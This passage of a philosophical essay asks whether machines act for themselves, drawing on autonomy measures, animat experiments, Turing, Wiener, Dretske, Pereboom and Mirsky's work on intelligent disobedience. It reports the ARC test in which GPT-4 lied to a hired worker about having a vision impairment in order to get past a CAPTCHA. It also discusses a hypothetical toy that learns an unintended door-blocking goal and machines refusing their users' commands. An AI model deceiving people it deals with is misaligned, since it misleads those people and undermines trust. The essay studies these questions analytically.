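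For Farnsworth, a system has a goal only if something inside it specifies the state to which it returns. A star keeps roughly the same size because its internal pressure balances gravity, but nothing in the star specifies that size. A cell that regulates its salt and water does have a goal, because something in the cell specifies the right level. Farnsworth's measure, "will-nestedness", is the number of nested levels of goal-directed control in a system. A star scores 0. The bacterium *E. coli*, which steers towards food using chemical machinery that it inherited and cannot revise, scores 1. An animal that can learn new goals in the service of older ones scores 2 or more.

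None of this rules out autonomous machines in principle. Farnsworth thinks that engineers could hypothetically build the control system of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, out of transistors. He also suspects that causal autonomy doesn't require full self-production, and that it may be enough for every part of a system to affect every other part, directly or indirectly. The two digits in the stairwell counter would already have closure by that weaker standard, so the theory would have to rely mainly on the requirement of a goal to distinguish autonomous systems from devices like the counter.

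### Measuring what comes from inside

Other researchers have tried to turn the idea into a number. They start from *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about a variable X, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. The *mutual information* between X and Y is H(X) − H(X | Y), the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

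Nils Bertschinger and colleagues used these quantities to propose a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). If Vₜ is the state of the system at time t, and one looks at the last m states of its environment, then

Aₘ = H(Vₜ | past environment) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, past environment)

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's present state that remains after accounting for what its surroundings have been doing. This uncertainty comes either from the system's own past or from chance. The second term is the part due to chance, which remains even after also accounting for the system's previous state. Subtracting it leaves only the contribution of the system's own past, so a lamp that flickered at random would score 0. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes the measure as combining the ideas that the history of the environment does not determine what the agent does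 and that the agent determines itself.

Suppose that in any given minute somebody presses the stairwell buttons with probability ½. Both lights are deterministic, so the second term is 0. Take m = 1, so that one knows only whether there was a press in the last minute. If there was, the counter is certainly at 3. If there was not, it is at 2 with probability ½, at 1 with probability ¼ and at 0 with probability ¼, which is an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average of 0 and 1.5 is 0.75 bits. In the chain, the first cell records the last minute's press, which one already knows, but the other two cells record the two minutes before that, at 1 bit each. So the chain scores 2 bits. Looking further back gives:

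| Minutes of past presses taken into account | Chain | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |
| 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two lights behave identically, but their scores differ until the calculation covers the previous three minutes. Both scores are then zero, because each light held only a memory of earlier presses. A later research report, also called *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Whether memory should count is debatable, since what the light remembers came from outside. But a creature that remembers where the food was an hour ago depends less on what is in front of it now.

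These figures depend on how often people press the buttons. In an empty building, neither light would ever leave its resting state, so there would be no uncertainty to measure and both scores would be 0, even though the wiring had not changed. An engineer could instead intervene by putting each light into every possible state and testing it with and without a press. With m = 1, she would get 0.75 bits for the counter and 2 bits for the chain, however often people pressed the buttons. Measures based on intervention therefore describe what a system's mechanism would do, rather than what the system has been observed to do in its surroundings.

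Intervention also helps when influence runs both ways. Suppose a resident presses the button whenever the lamp goes out. The lamp and the presses now affect each other, so subtracting everything the presses predict would attribute to the resident some behaviour that the lamp itself causes. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest leaving the environment out of the formula when the system fully controls it. For mutual influence, they define a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the system and its environment interact.

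Even that version leaves one kind of case unresolved. Each press of an ordinary push switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If the switch is as likely to be pressed as not, knowing only whether it is pressed, or only whether the lamp is on now, does not help predict the lamp's next state. Knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty, so there is no correct way to say how much of the result is due to the finger and how much to the lamp. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) calls such cases synergistic.

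### Creatures that catch blocks

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) looked for internal causes in simulated creatures called animats. An animat moves sideways along the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high, whose left and right edges join up. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat must catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has at most eight nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes between them), each of which is on or off. The animat is three squares wide, with a sensor at each end that comes on when a block is directly overhead at any height. A single sensor reading doesn't show which way a block is drifting, so every animat needs some memory.

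The researchers evolved the animats' brains rather than designing them. For each of three conditions, they started 50 populations of 100 animats with random genomes and ran them for 30,000 generations. Animats that correctly caught or avoided more blocks left more offspring, and mutations changed how their nodes were connected and what each node did.

| Condition | Sensors | Catch | Avoid | Populations reaching 80% success |
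|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 11 of 50 |

Juel and colleagues then asked what caused each movement. They looked for the earlier state of the sensors and hidden nodes that the state of the motors did most to pin down, and called the amount its *causal strength*. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand, in which a motor comes on only if both of its two inputs are on. Before one looks at the motor, the probability that both inputs were on is ¼. If the motor is on, they must both have been on, so the probability rises to 1 and the causal strength is

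log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits

If the motor is off, one input being off is enough to explain it. Knowing that the motor is off raises the probability that this input was off only from ½ to ⅔, so the causal strength is log₂(⅔ ÷ ½), or 0.415 bits. A node can therefore be a cause by being off. The method also looks for a separate cause of the two motors' joint state, and counts only the part that the motors considered separately do not account for.

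When a cause includes sensors as well as hidden nodes, Juel and colleagues divide its strength equally among them. In one of their examples, a sensor and a hidden node together caused a motor to be off. This cause had a strength of 1.415 bits, so each gets about 0.71 bits. The same movement by the same animat can have different causes at different times.

A hidden node may only be relaying what a sensor detected a moment earlier, so Juel and colleagues traced causes back more than one step. They started with all the nodes that had directly caused a movement, found the causes of those nodes' states one step earlier, and repeated this until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps. The trace should reach the sensors quickly if the action begins with sensing the block, but keep leading back to hidden nodes if the action depends on memory.

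In the 11 successful populations of the one-sensor condition, hidden nodes had a larger share of the causal strength than at baseline, both in the direct causes and along the whole chain. This fits the idea that an animat with less sensory input must rely more on memory. On the hard task, the chains were also longer and more complex than at baseline, but the contributions of the sensors and the hidden nodes both grew along the chain, and the internal share was no higher. Making the task harder was therefore not enough to make the animats' actions come more from within.

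The method of dividing causal credit among nodes could explain part of the one-sensor result. In a one-sensor animat, four hidden nodes and one sensor can cause a movement, while a baseline animat has four hidden nodes and two sensors that can do so. If causes were spread across these nodes at random, hidden nodes would account for 80% of them with one sensor and 67% with two. This would not explain why the causal chains lasted longer, because the researchers corrected their duration for the number of nodes. They also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a cause of a cause is always itself a cause.

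### Equal success with different wiring

The animats faced different conditions, so we might expect their brains to differ. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) instead compared agents that had solved the same task equally well. They had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the simplest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In two others, its meaning changed from trial to trial, so an agent had to discover and remember it, or find a way to manage without it.

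Of the 150 agents that Albantakis took from separate runs of evolution, 97 completed every path. Their wiring ranged from one-way connections between nodes, with some nodes also feeding back to themselves, to connections through which all the hidden nodes influenced one another.

Bertschinger's measure, calculated from what the agents did, hardly reflected these differences and depended more on the task than on the agent. With a four-step history, it was close to 0 bits for the agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the others, probably because the others had to remember one fact about what the symbols meant. The version based on intervention varied widely among agents doing the same task, as did the share of the causes of their movements that lay in hidden nodes. This share did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

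These results do not quite show that machines with the same behaviour can differ in autonomy, because the agents were equally successful but did not all behave alike. Two had evolved to ignore the turn symbols. The stairwell lights are a clearer example, though a much less interesting one.

Albantakis also calculated Φ ("phi"), the central quantity of *integrated information theory* (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Φ measures how much more a system constrains itself as a whole than its parts do separately. To calculate it, one divides the system in two, disables the connections from one part to the other, and measures how much the pattern of causes and effects inside the system changes. One repeats this for every possible division, in both directions. Φ is the smallest change that any of these cuts produces.

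The chain in the first stairwell light has no connections from its last cell to the other two. A cut that disables connections in that direction therefore changes nothing, so Φ is 0. Φ is also 0 for any purely feed-forward network, one in which signals travel only from input towards output, however large it is and however well it performs. In the counter, each digit feeds the other, so any cut between them severs a connection and Φ can be above zero.

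An animat's sensors influence its hidden nodes but receive nothing back from them, and the hidden nodes influence its motors but receive nothing back from those either. Albantakis and colleagues accept that this way of drawing boundaries makes the sensors and motors technically part of the animat's environment. If a self-driving car had a similar layout, its cameras and engine would be part of the car but not part of whatever was driving it.

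### Whether the wiring should matter

The measures rank systems differently by autonomy. When one looks back a minute or two, the chain has a higher Aₘ than the counter, but its Φ is 0. Albantakis replies that the measures capture different aspects of autonomy: how far a system determines its own states, whether it forms a unit distinct from its surroundings, and whether its internal mechanisms determine its actions. That is reasonable, since height and weight can also rank two people differently without either being wrong. But somebody still has to choose which aspect decides whether a machine acts for itself, because the calculations cannot settle it.

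The calculations are also feasible only for tiny systems. Albantakis and colleagues described one animat in finer detail, as 72 logic gates, 43 of which made up its three hidden nodes. Those 43 gates have nearly nine trillion subsets, too many for the standard software to check, so the researchers relied on shortcuts made possible by the network's simple layout. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), which studies large systems, describes measuring autonomy in practice as formidably difficult.

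Defenders reply that integrated information can be estimated. Farnsworth reports that Antonopoulos and colleagues estimated it from the simulated activity of 277 neurons of a nematode worm and found it was above zero across a wide range of settings. Defenders also reply that the finest level of detail may be the wrong one to use. In the 72-gate animat, Φ was only 0.032 at the level of the gates but higher when Albantakis and colleagues treated each group of gates as a single node. The movement "left" as a whole had its own cause only at that coarser level. Albantakis and colleagues could not check every possible grouping, so Φ might have been higher still at some other level.

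Language models are far too large for an exact calculation of Φ. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) therefore replaces Φ with a simpler quantity, which it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, and trains the model to increase it. The paper does not claim that a high score would make a model conscious. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures how parts of a model share and combine information. This requires choosing what to count as a part and what to count as a moment, and the paper treats the production of each token as one time step. Neither quantity measures how much of a model's behaviour comes from within.

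It is not obvious whether a language model contains the right sort of loop. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes the usual design as a stack of layers between an input and an output. While the model produces one token, signals only go up the stack, as in the chain, so Φ for that network would be 0. But the model then adds the token to the text and reads the longer text before producing the next one. The system therefore contains a loop if the text is part of it, but not if the text is part of the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues had warned that the line between system and environment, which their measure assumes, is more problematic than it looks.

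IIT is controversial. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) cites a work that calls the theory pseudoscience and another that tests it against a rival. Farnsworth avoids much of this dispute by using integrated information only to measure how far a network forms a whole, without accepting that it explains consciousness.

Another criticism, called the *unfolding argument*, also applies to autonomy. Over any limited period, an engineer can replace a network that has loops with a larger one that has none and behaves identically, much as the chain can replace the counter. If the argument is right, no experiment that looks only at behaviour could show that Φ matters. A functionalist will go further and deny that the two networks differ in autonomy at all. If both lights respond identically to every possible sequence of presses, it is hard to see what it would mean for one to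 act more for itself than the other.

Albantakis argues that autonomy should depend on a system's mechanisms, not just its behaviour. The same problem arises in research on language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models can detect their own internal states, acknowledges that under some theories its results might mean very different things depending on the mechanisms behind them.

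A functionalist such as List can partly agree with Albantakis, because List's test distinguishes a delivery robot with a goal in its memory from one that a clerk steers with a joystick, even if both make the same turns. But the test doesn't support Albantakis's further claim that the wiring inside the first robot must form a loop.

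## Can something designed or trained by others be a source of action?

Suppose engineers learned what wiring a machine needs to act for itself and built a robot with it. They would still have put the wiring there, along with the robot's goals or the procedure that produced them. People have argued since the 1840s about whether a thing made this way could originate what it does, and the early writers on both sides conceded more than their best-known remarks suggest.

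### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she thought it could produce answers that nobody knew beforehand. It could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She also imagined setting it to work on arbitrarily invented laws, to get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She did deny that it could anticipate a mathematical truth by itself.

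The mathematician Alan Turing answered several versions of Lovelace's objection, including the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing (1950) replies that machines often surprise him, because he works out what to expect in a hurry and gets it wrong. He thinks philosophers overlook this because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He did not expect the reply to silence his critics, and it doesn't answer Lovelace, who had already allowed that a machine could produce answers nobody knew beforehand.

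Turing's reply about learning is better. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Lovelace's phrase fits such a machine badly, because the teacher does not know how to order the steps it ends up taking.

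Turing accepted that some rules must stay fixed even in a learning machine, and that the rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind". Lovelace could therefore point to the fixed rules and say that somebody ordered the machine to learn. Turing also agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. But he asked how anyone could be certain that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If it had, then either machines can originate things as people do, or people originate less than they think.

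### A checkers program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers. It chose moves by adding up weighted factors, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped playing, went through the record of past games, and changed the weights to those that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was markedly better than its programmer.

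A much simpler program shows how this could happen. Suppose it considers only its lead in pieces, p, and the number of moves open to it, m, and scores each position as

4p + m

A move that leaves it one piece ahead with two moves open scores 6. Giving up that piece to have five moves open scores 5, so the program keeps the piece. Now suppose that the record of past games changes the formula to

3p + 2m

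The scores become 7 and 10, and the program sacrifices the piece. Nobody told it to make that sacrifice, but a programmer chose both factors and told it to prefer the weights that win.

Wiener granted that the list of factors might be rigid, and that people may in principle be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later". But he worried that they might understand it too late. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that makers do not have completely effective control over learning machines, which is a weaker claim than that the machines have wills of their own.

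Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, except in rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He considers its apparent intentions to be the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules. Popa makes much the same point about sub-goals. On Samuel's view, the sacrificed piece served the programmer's intention to win, even if the programmer would never have thought of giving it up.

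But Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He evidently thought both options absurd. Some philosophers accept something close to the second, and he has no reply to them, because his argument assumes that people are different in kind from machines.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears about automation "largely unjustified". He also noted that Wiener had been too pessimistic in 1952 about what computers would be able to do. Samuel's verdict on those fears is about whether computers had done harm by 1981, so it isn't evidence about whether they originate anything. In 1960 the two men mostly did not contradict each other. Wiener was writing about what makers can understand in time to intervene, and Samuel about whose purposes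 a machine serves, so both could be right about the checkers program.

### Unforeseen is not the same as originated

Turing wrote a program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another one within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. An onlooker could hardly have predicted the replies, but few people would say that the program originated them in any interesting sense.

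Whether a machine's action is its own does not depend on whether anyone foresaw it, because what people know can change while the machine stays the same. Suppose one engineer runs a simulation and learns that a delivery robot will turn left at noon, but her colleague doesn't see the result. If being unforeseen made the turn the robot's own, it would be the robot's own for him but not for her. People's actions can also be foreseen and still be theirs. A father who leaves a cake on the kitchen table may know that his daughter will take a slice, but taking it is still her action.

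People probably confuse the two ideas because foresight affects blame. A maker is at fault for taking no precautions against an injury they could have foreseen, but may have an excuse if they could not have foreseen it. Excusing the maker does not make the machine the source of the injury, because there may be no culprit, as when lightning sets fire to a barn.

### The visitor and the electrician

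When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell rings now. An electrician's work years ago explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than opening the garage. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the first kind of cause a *triggering cause* and the second a *structuring cause*. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heating, but somebody's past actions explain why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske's example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming explain why the one produces the other.

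Users are mostly triggering causes of what a machine does, and makers are mostly structuring causes. A passenwho asks for the airport triggers the drive, and the people who built and trained the car are the reason that request produces a drive to the airport. If a driver presses the pedal of a car with a hidden speed limiter, her foot triggers the acceleration, and the maker's setting is why the car stops accelerating at 70 miles per hour. So "the user did it" and "the maker did it" can both be true, because the first explains what set the machine off and the second explains why it responded as it did.

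Whether a cause is structuring or triggering depends on which effect one is explaining. Ludwig points out that a structuring cause of one effect is also a triggering cause of another. The electrician's work triggered the connection between button and bell, and someone else's work explains why connecting those two wires completes a circuit. A maker can therefore also be a user, as when a car company trains its software with a program it bought from another firm.

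So far the machine itself has supplied neither kind of cause. Dretske thought that learning could change this. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates that the light is on, and with practice this state comes to control the rat's paw *because* of what it indicates. Dretske held that the state then becomes a belief, and that its meaning helps to explain why the rat is now wired as it is. The current in a doorbell's wire indicates that a visitor is at the door, but it controls the bell only because the electrician knew what it would indicate.

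Ludwig objects that the state's meaning cannot explain why it came to control the movement, because on Dretske's account the state gets its meaning by coming to control it. The explanation is the earlier fact that the state was correlated with the light. This objection seems right as a criticism of Dretske's theory of beliefs, but it doesn't undermine the narrower point that a learner's own interactions with its surroundings, rather than an electrician's plan, can be among the structuring causes of what it does.

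### Professor Plum

Even so, people usually arrange for a machine to learn and decide what it will gain by learning. Philosophers have asked what would follow if somebody arranged a human life in the same way. In a series of cases devised by Derk Pereboom, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists intervene in Plum's brain as he deliberates, so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason that way. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything. He acts on his own desires in all four. Pereboom argues:

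1. Plum does not deserve blame if neuroscientists produced his selfish reasoning.
2. No difference between that case and an ordinary life in a deterministic world affects whether Plum deserves blame.
3. Therefore, in a deterministic world, nobody deserves blame for what they do.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument has the same conclusion but uses a single case. The goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, and she makes this egg because it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. He does it after thinking it over in the normal way. If Ernie isn't responsible for doing it, and nothing important distinguishes him from anyone else in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is responsible for what they do. Mele does not claim that the argument succeeds.

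Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) apply ideas of this kind to robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They rely on a different part of Mele's work, his view that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they got their values. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents are not responsible for an action if it comes from values that others gave them in a way that bypassed their control over their own mental lives.
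2. The people who make a robot give it its values in this way.
3. Therefore, a robot is not responsible for actions that come from those values, even if it has every other capacity that responsibility requires.

Both arguments are about responsibility, and someone can be the source of an action without deserving blame for it. If neuroscientists programmed Plum as a baby, and forty years later he plans and carries out White's murder, it is natural to say that Plum killed White and that the neuroscientists are to blame for making him a killer. Pereboom has a stricter notion of a source, on which a person is the source of an action only if it does not trace back to factors beyond that person's control. By that standard, machines are not sources of their actions, but neither are people if determinism is true.

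### Two replies

One reply is that people do not choose what formed them either. Everyone gets their first values from genes, parents and teachers, and few people conclude that nobody ever acts. This challenges Hakli and Mäkelä's second premise. Brainwashing an adult bypasses the control she already has over her own mind, but a new robot, like a newborn baby, has no such control to bypass. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that children gradually learn to revise the values their parents gave them. Some machines can revise their goals too, but by procedures that engineers wrote, and a critic will say that children did not create their own ability to revise their values either.

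Another difference is that Diana intended what Ernie would do, while parents rarely plan their children's lives in such detail. If her intention is what undermines Ernie's responsibility, the argument applies well to a machine whose designers wrote its goals, but badly to a trained machine with a goal nobody wanted, such as the toy that keeps blocking the lodger's door. If her intention makes no difference, an egg put together by a freak storm would raise the same doubt about responsibility. The argument then no longer depends on having a maker, and again seems to apply to everybody.

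The other reply is that whether a system is a source of action depends on how it is organised now, not on how it came to be that way. Harry Frankfurt, who gave the example of the driver coasting downhill, took this view of people. Ludwig gives a case that supports it, though he was arguing against Dretske. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, and he opened a window, you would still say that he did it because he wanted fresh air. That could be true even though he had no childhood. Machines make such cases realistic. An engineer can train one robot for a year and copy its memory into a second robot in a few minutes, and it would be strange if only the first were acting for itself.

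A drawback of this reply is that it also applies to the brainwashed adult. If somebody rewires a woman overnight so that she loves gambling, and she is now organised just like a woman who came to love it gradually, then on this view each is equally the source of her own bets. Many people find this hard to accept. It seems easier to accept about a copied robot, perhaps because the copying did not override anyone's earlier values.

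### The start button

Another argument concerns who starts a machine rather than where its goals came from. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person must press a button to begin each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car works but differs from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because they were running a program that provided for adaptation from the start. He extends the case to a factory that can make any object, where someone would still have to press the button and say what to make.

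Calderonio's paper was prompted by an experiment by the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the language model GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When a worker GPT-4 had contacted online asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested using the worker and prompted the model to reason about its reply, but had not told it to lie. Calderonio argues that a machine does nothing without an external trigger, whereas an organism acts without one.

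Programs often start other programs, and this makes the argument harder to apply. Suppose a technician starts a scheduler on an office computer. Every night, the scheduler's clock starts a second program, which checks the disks. If a disk is nearly full, the second program starts a third, which deletes old files. Five years after the technician leaves the company, the third program deletes a contract that somebody needed.

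Calderonio can still trace the deletion back through the chain to the technician, and if she had never started the scheduler, the contract would have survived. But starting it was necessary for everything the programs ever did, including on the nights when they deleted nothing, so it can't explain why they deleted the contract. The explanation lies in the rule for choosing files, the state of the disk, and the people who wrote the rule. The technician is like the visitor who rings the doorbell, since it is the electrician's work that explains why the bell plays a tune at full volume.

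It is also unclear why the chain should stop with the technician, since her manager told her to start the scheduler and a college taught her how. Calderonio argues that an alarm clock is not a start button for a sleeper, because the sleeper can choose to stay in bed, while a factory cannot object once someone has pressed its button. This suggests that the chain stops with the technician because she could have refused. But then the ability to refuse distinguishes people from machines, rather than the fact that machines need starting.

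Calderonio considers giving a program the ability to refuse by adding a clause that makes it disregard instructions at random. He argues that any refusal would express the will of the programmer who added the clause. That is plausible for a random clause, which gives the program no reason to refuse one thing rather than another. But as a general principle, it means that a machine's refusals belong to whoever made it able to refuse. This raises Hakli and Mäkelä's question again, because a person's ability to refuse also came from outside.

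He is more convincing about responsibility, where he agrees with Nyholm that unpredictability alone is no excuse. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon knows that it may make mistakes, and so can be to blame if it kills the wrong person. But this would be true whether or not the weapon was an agent. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites people, but the dog still did the biting.

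### Goals that nobody wrote down

Training weakens Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are its programmer's. Samuel could point to the line of code that told his program to prefer winning weights. The designers of the toy at the lodger's door wrote a line that rewards hours of play, but they neither wrote nor wanted its goal of blocking the door. That doesn't show that the toy itself is the source of the goal.

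One could investigate this by repeating the training. Suppose the designers train ten toys with the same reward in identical flats, and the toys differ only in their first few moves, which are random. Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines. If all ten toys learn to block doors, then the reward and the flat account for the goal, and the designers put it there without realising. If only three do, the designers' choices made door-blocking possible but cannot explain why these three learned it, because the choices were the same for all ten; the random moves explain that. So chance is a third possible source, besides the maker and the machine, of a goal that nobody intended.

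Suppose one of the three toys wandered into a doorway by chance on its first day, and the child stayed and played with it. That reward made the toy a little more likely to go there again, and each time it did, it had another chance to learn what happens in doorways. After a few months, most of the experiences it had learned from were results of its own earlier behaviour.

In supervised learning, people typically give a program inputs paired with the correct outputs, and the program's answers do not affect which example comes next. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. Both meet Dretske's criteria, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, so it produces systems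 that exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next. Butlin discusses only minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else, and sets aside the planning and self-reflection that people are capable of.

On this account, the toy's own behaviour is one of the structuring causes of what it does at the lodger's door, along with the designers' reward and an accident on its first day. Similarly, a man might become a gambler because he won his first bet by luck and kept going back to the racecourse. The difference is that engineers often stop a machine's learning before they sell it. A toy whose learning stopped at the factory may still go around the sofa to reach the door, but nothing that happens in the lodger's flat will change its goal there.

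## Does obedience make a machine an instrument, and disobedience make it autonomous?

Four very simple devices are enough to show that we can't judge where a machine's movements come from by whether it obeys. The lodger makes this mistake if he orders the toy away from his door, it stays put, and he decides that it has a will of its own. A passenger makes it too if she decides that a driverless taxi is only a tool because it took her exactly where she asked.

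### Four devices

Each device receives a command, C, which is 1 for "go" and 0 for "stop". Each also contains a switch, M, which is either 1 or 0. The device's action, A, is 1 if it goes and 0 if it stops. C and M are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

- A *throttle* does what the command says: A = C.
- A *jammed throttle* always goes: A = 1.
- A *device with a veto* goes only if the command is "go" and its switch is also at 1: A = C AND M.
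- A *self-directed device* ignores the command and follows its switch: A = M.

One can measure responsiveness by the mutual information between the command and the action, which is how much an onlooker who sees only the action learns about the command. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for the switch.

| Device | Commands obeyed | Information about C | Information about M |
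|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Jammed throttle | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Device with a veto | 75% | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Self-directed device | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the veto needs calculating. The device goes in one case out of four, and the uncertainty about an event with a probability of ¼ is 0.811 bits. If the command is "stop", the device certainly stops, so no uncertainty remains. If the command is "go", the outcome depends on the switch, so 1 bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so knowing the command removes 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. C and M are interchangeable in the formula, so the figure for M is the same.

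The jammed throttle neither obeys nor governs itself, because its action depends on neither the command nor the switch. It keeps going when the driver wants to stop, which may feel like defiance to the driver. Counting ignored commands would not distinguish it from the self-directed device, because each matches half of the commands by chance. The amount of information the action carries about the command doesn't measure obedience either, since a device that did the opposite of every command, like the car with reversed steering, would score a full bit.

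The figures for the device with a veto don't settle how to divide the credit between driver and machine. The two values of 0.311 add up to only 0.623 of the 0.811 bits, because some of what happens depends on C and M jointly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* describes a convention that credits the surroundings with everything they can predict and the system only with the rest. This would give the command 0.311 bits and the switch 0.5. Crediting the system first would reverse the two figures, even though the device would be the same.

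### Replacing the switch with a coin

If the self-directed device tossed a coin each time instead of checking its switch, every number in the table would stay the same. But the device would then go and stop at random, and hardly anyone would call that governing itself. We therefore cannot use these figures to distinguish self-direction from noise.

The measure Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in *Autonomy* is better because it uses successive states of a system and subtracts whatever is due to chance. But an engineer could toss the coin a million times at the factory, print the results on a tape and have the device read them in order. Each position on the tape fixes the next, so the device's past would determine what it does. The device would then score above zero for an onlooker who doesn't know its place on the tape, even though it would be no better at directing itself than it was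 with the coin.

The figures also depend on correctly labelling M as internal. The owner of the toy car that picks up the neighbour's transmitter could easily mistake a child's signals for the car's own decisions.

Mutual information also doesn't show that one thing causes another, which is why *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) rejects it as a measure of how far a system produces itself. If a child in the passenger seat copies the car's every turn with a toy steering wheel, her wheel will match the car's path perfectly without affecting it. An engineer can rule this out by choosing the commands at random, but not by using a log of what drivers happened to ask for. This is why C and M are coin tosses here.

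### A guide dog at the kerb

Like the device with a veto, a guide dog can refuse a command. It is trained not to move if its handler says "forward" when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that engineers should build machines that can do the same. She distinguishes such refusals from breakdowns, such as a factory robot's arm stopping because of a faulty motor, which she calls only perceived disobedience. She also cites an argument by Thomas Arnold, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that an agent must understand an instruction to disobey it. By that standard, the device with a veto cannot disobey, because it is too simple to understand instructions.

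Mirsky and the computer scientist Peter Stone have described what a more capable machine would need to do. It would keep a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and work out her current goal and how she plans to reach it. If the plan conflicted with either goal, the machine would decide whether to ask, suggest something else or refuse. Suppose a handler tells a guide robot to take the next turning. The turning itself is safe, so a robot that only checked for traffic would take it. The more capable robot recognises that the route leads to a crossing she cannot manage, and proposes another way to the same place.

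The robot refuses the handler's instruction in order to get her where she wants to go, so its refusal makes it more useful to her as an instrument. Someone who thinks machines are only instruments can accept this example without changing their view.

Mirsky considers the objection that a machine cannot really disobey if its developers programmed it to refuse. She replies that the machine disobeys the user, not the developers, and that this disobedience is genuine from the user's point of view. This is a good answer about disobedience, but it also means that a machine can disobey its user and obey its developers with the same refusal. The refusal alone is therefore poor evidence that the machine is acting for itself.

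The top of her scale of disobedience is more demanding, because the machine must reject its whole mission. Her example is a program that runs a farm and decides to switch it to a crop outside its original mission. In 2025 she thought the deliberation this requires was still beyond existing technology, and she wanted human designers to keep ultimate control. Even here, one would need to know why the program switched crops, because a wrong entry in its crop list could lead it to order the same seed.

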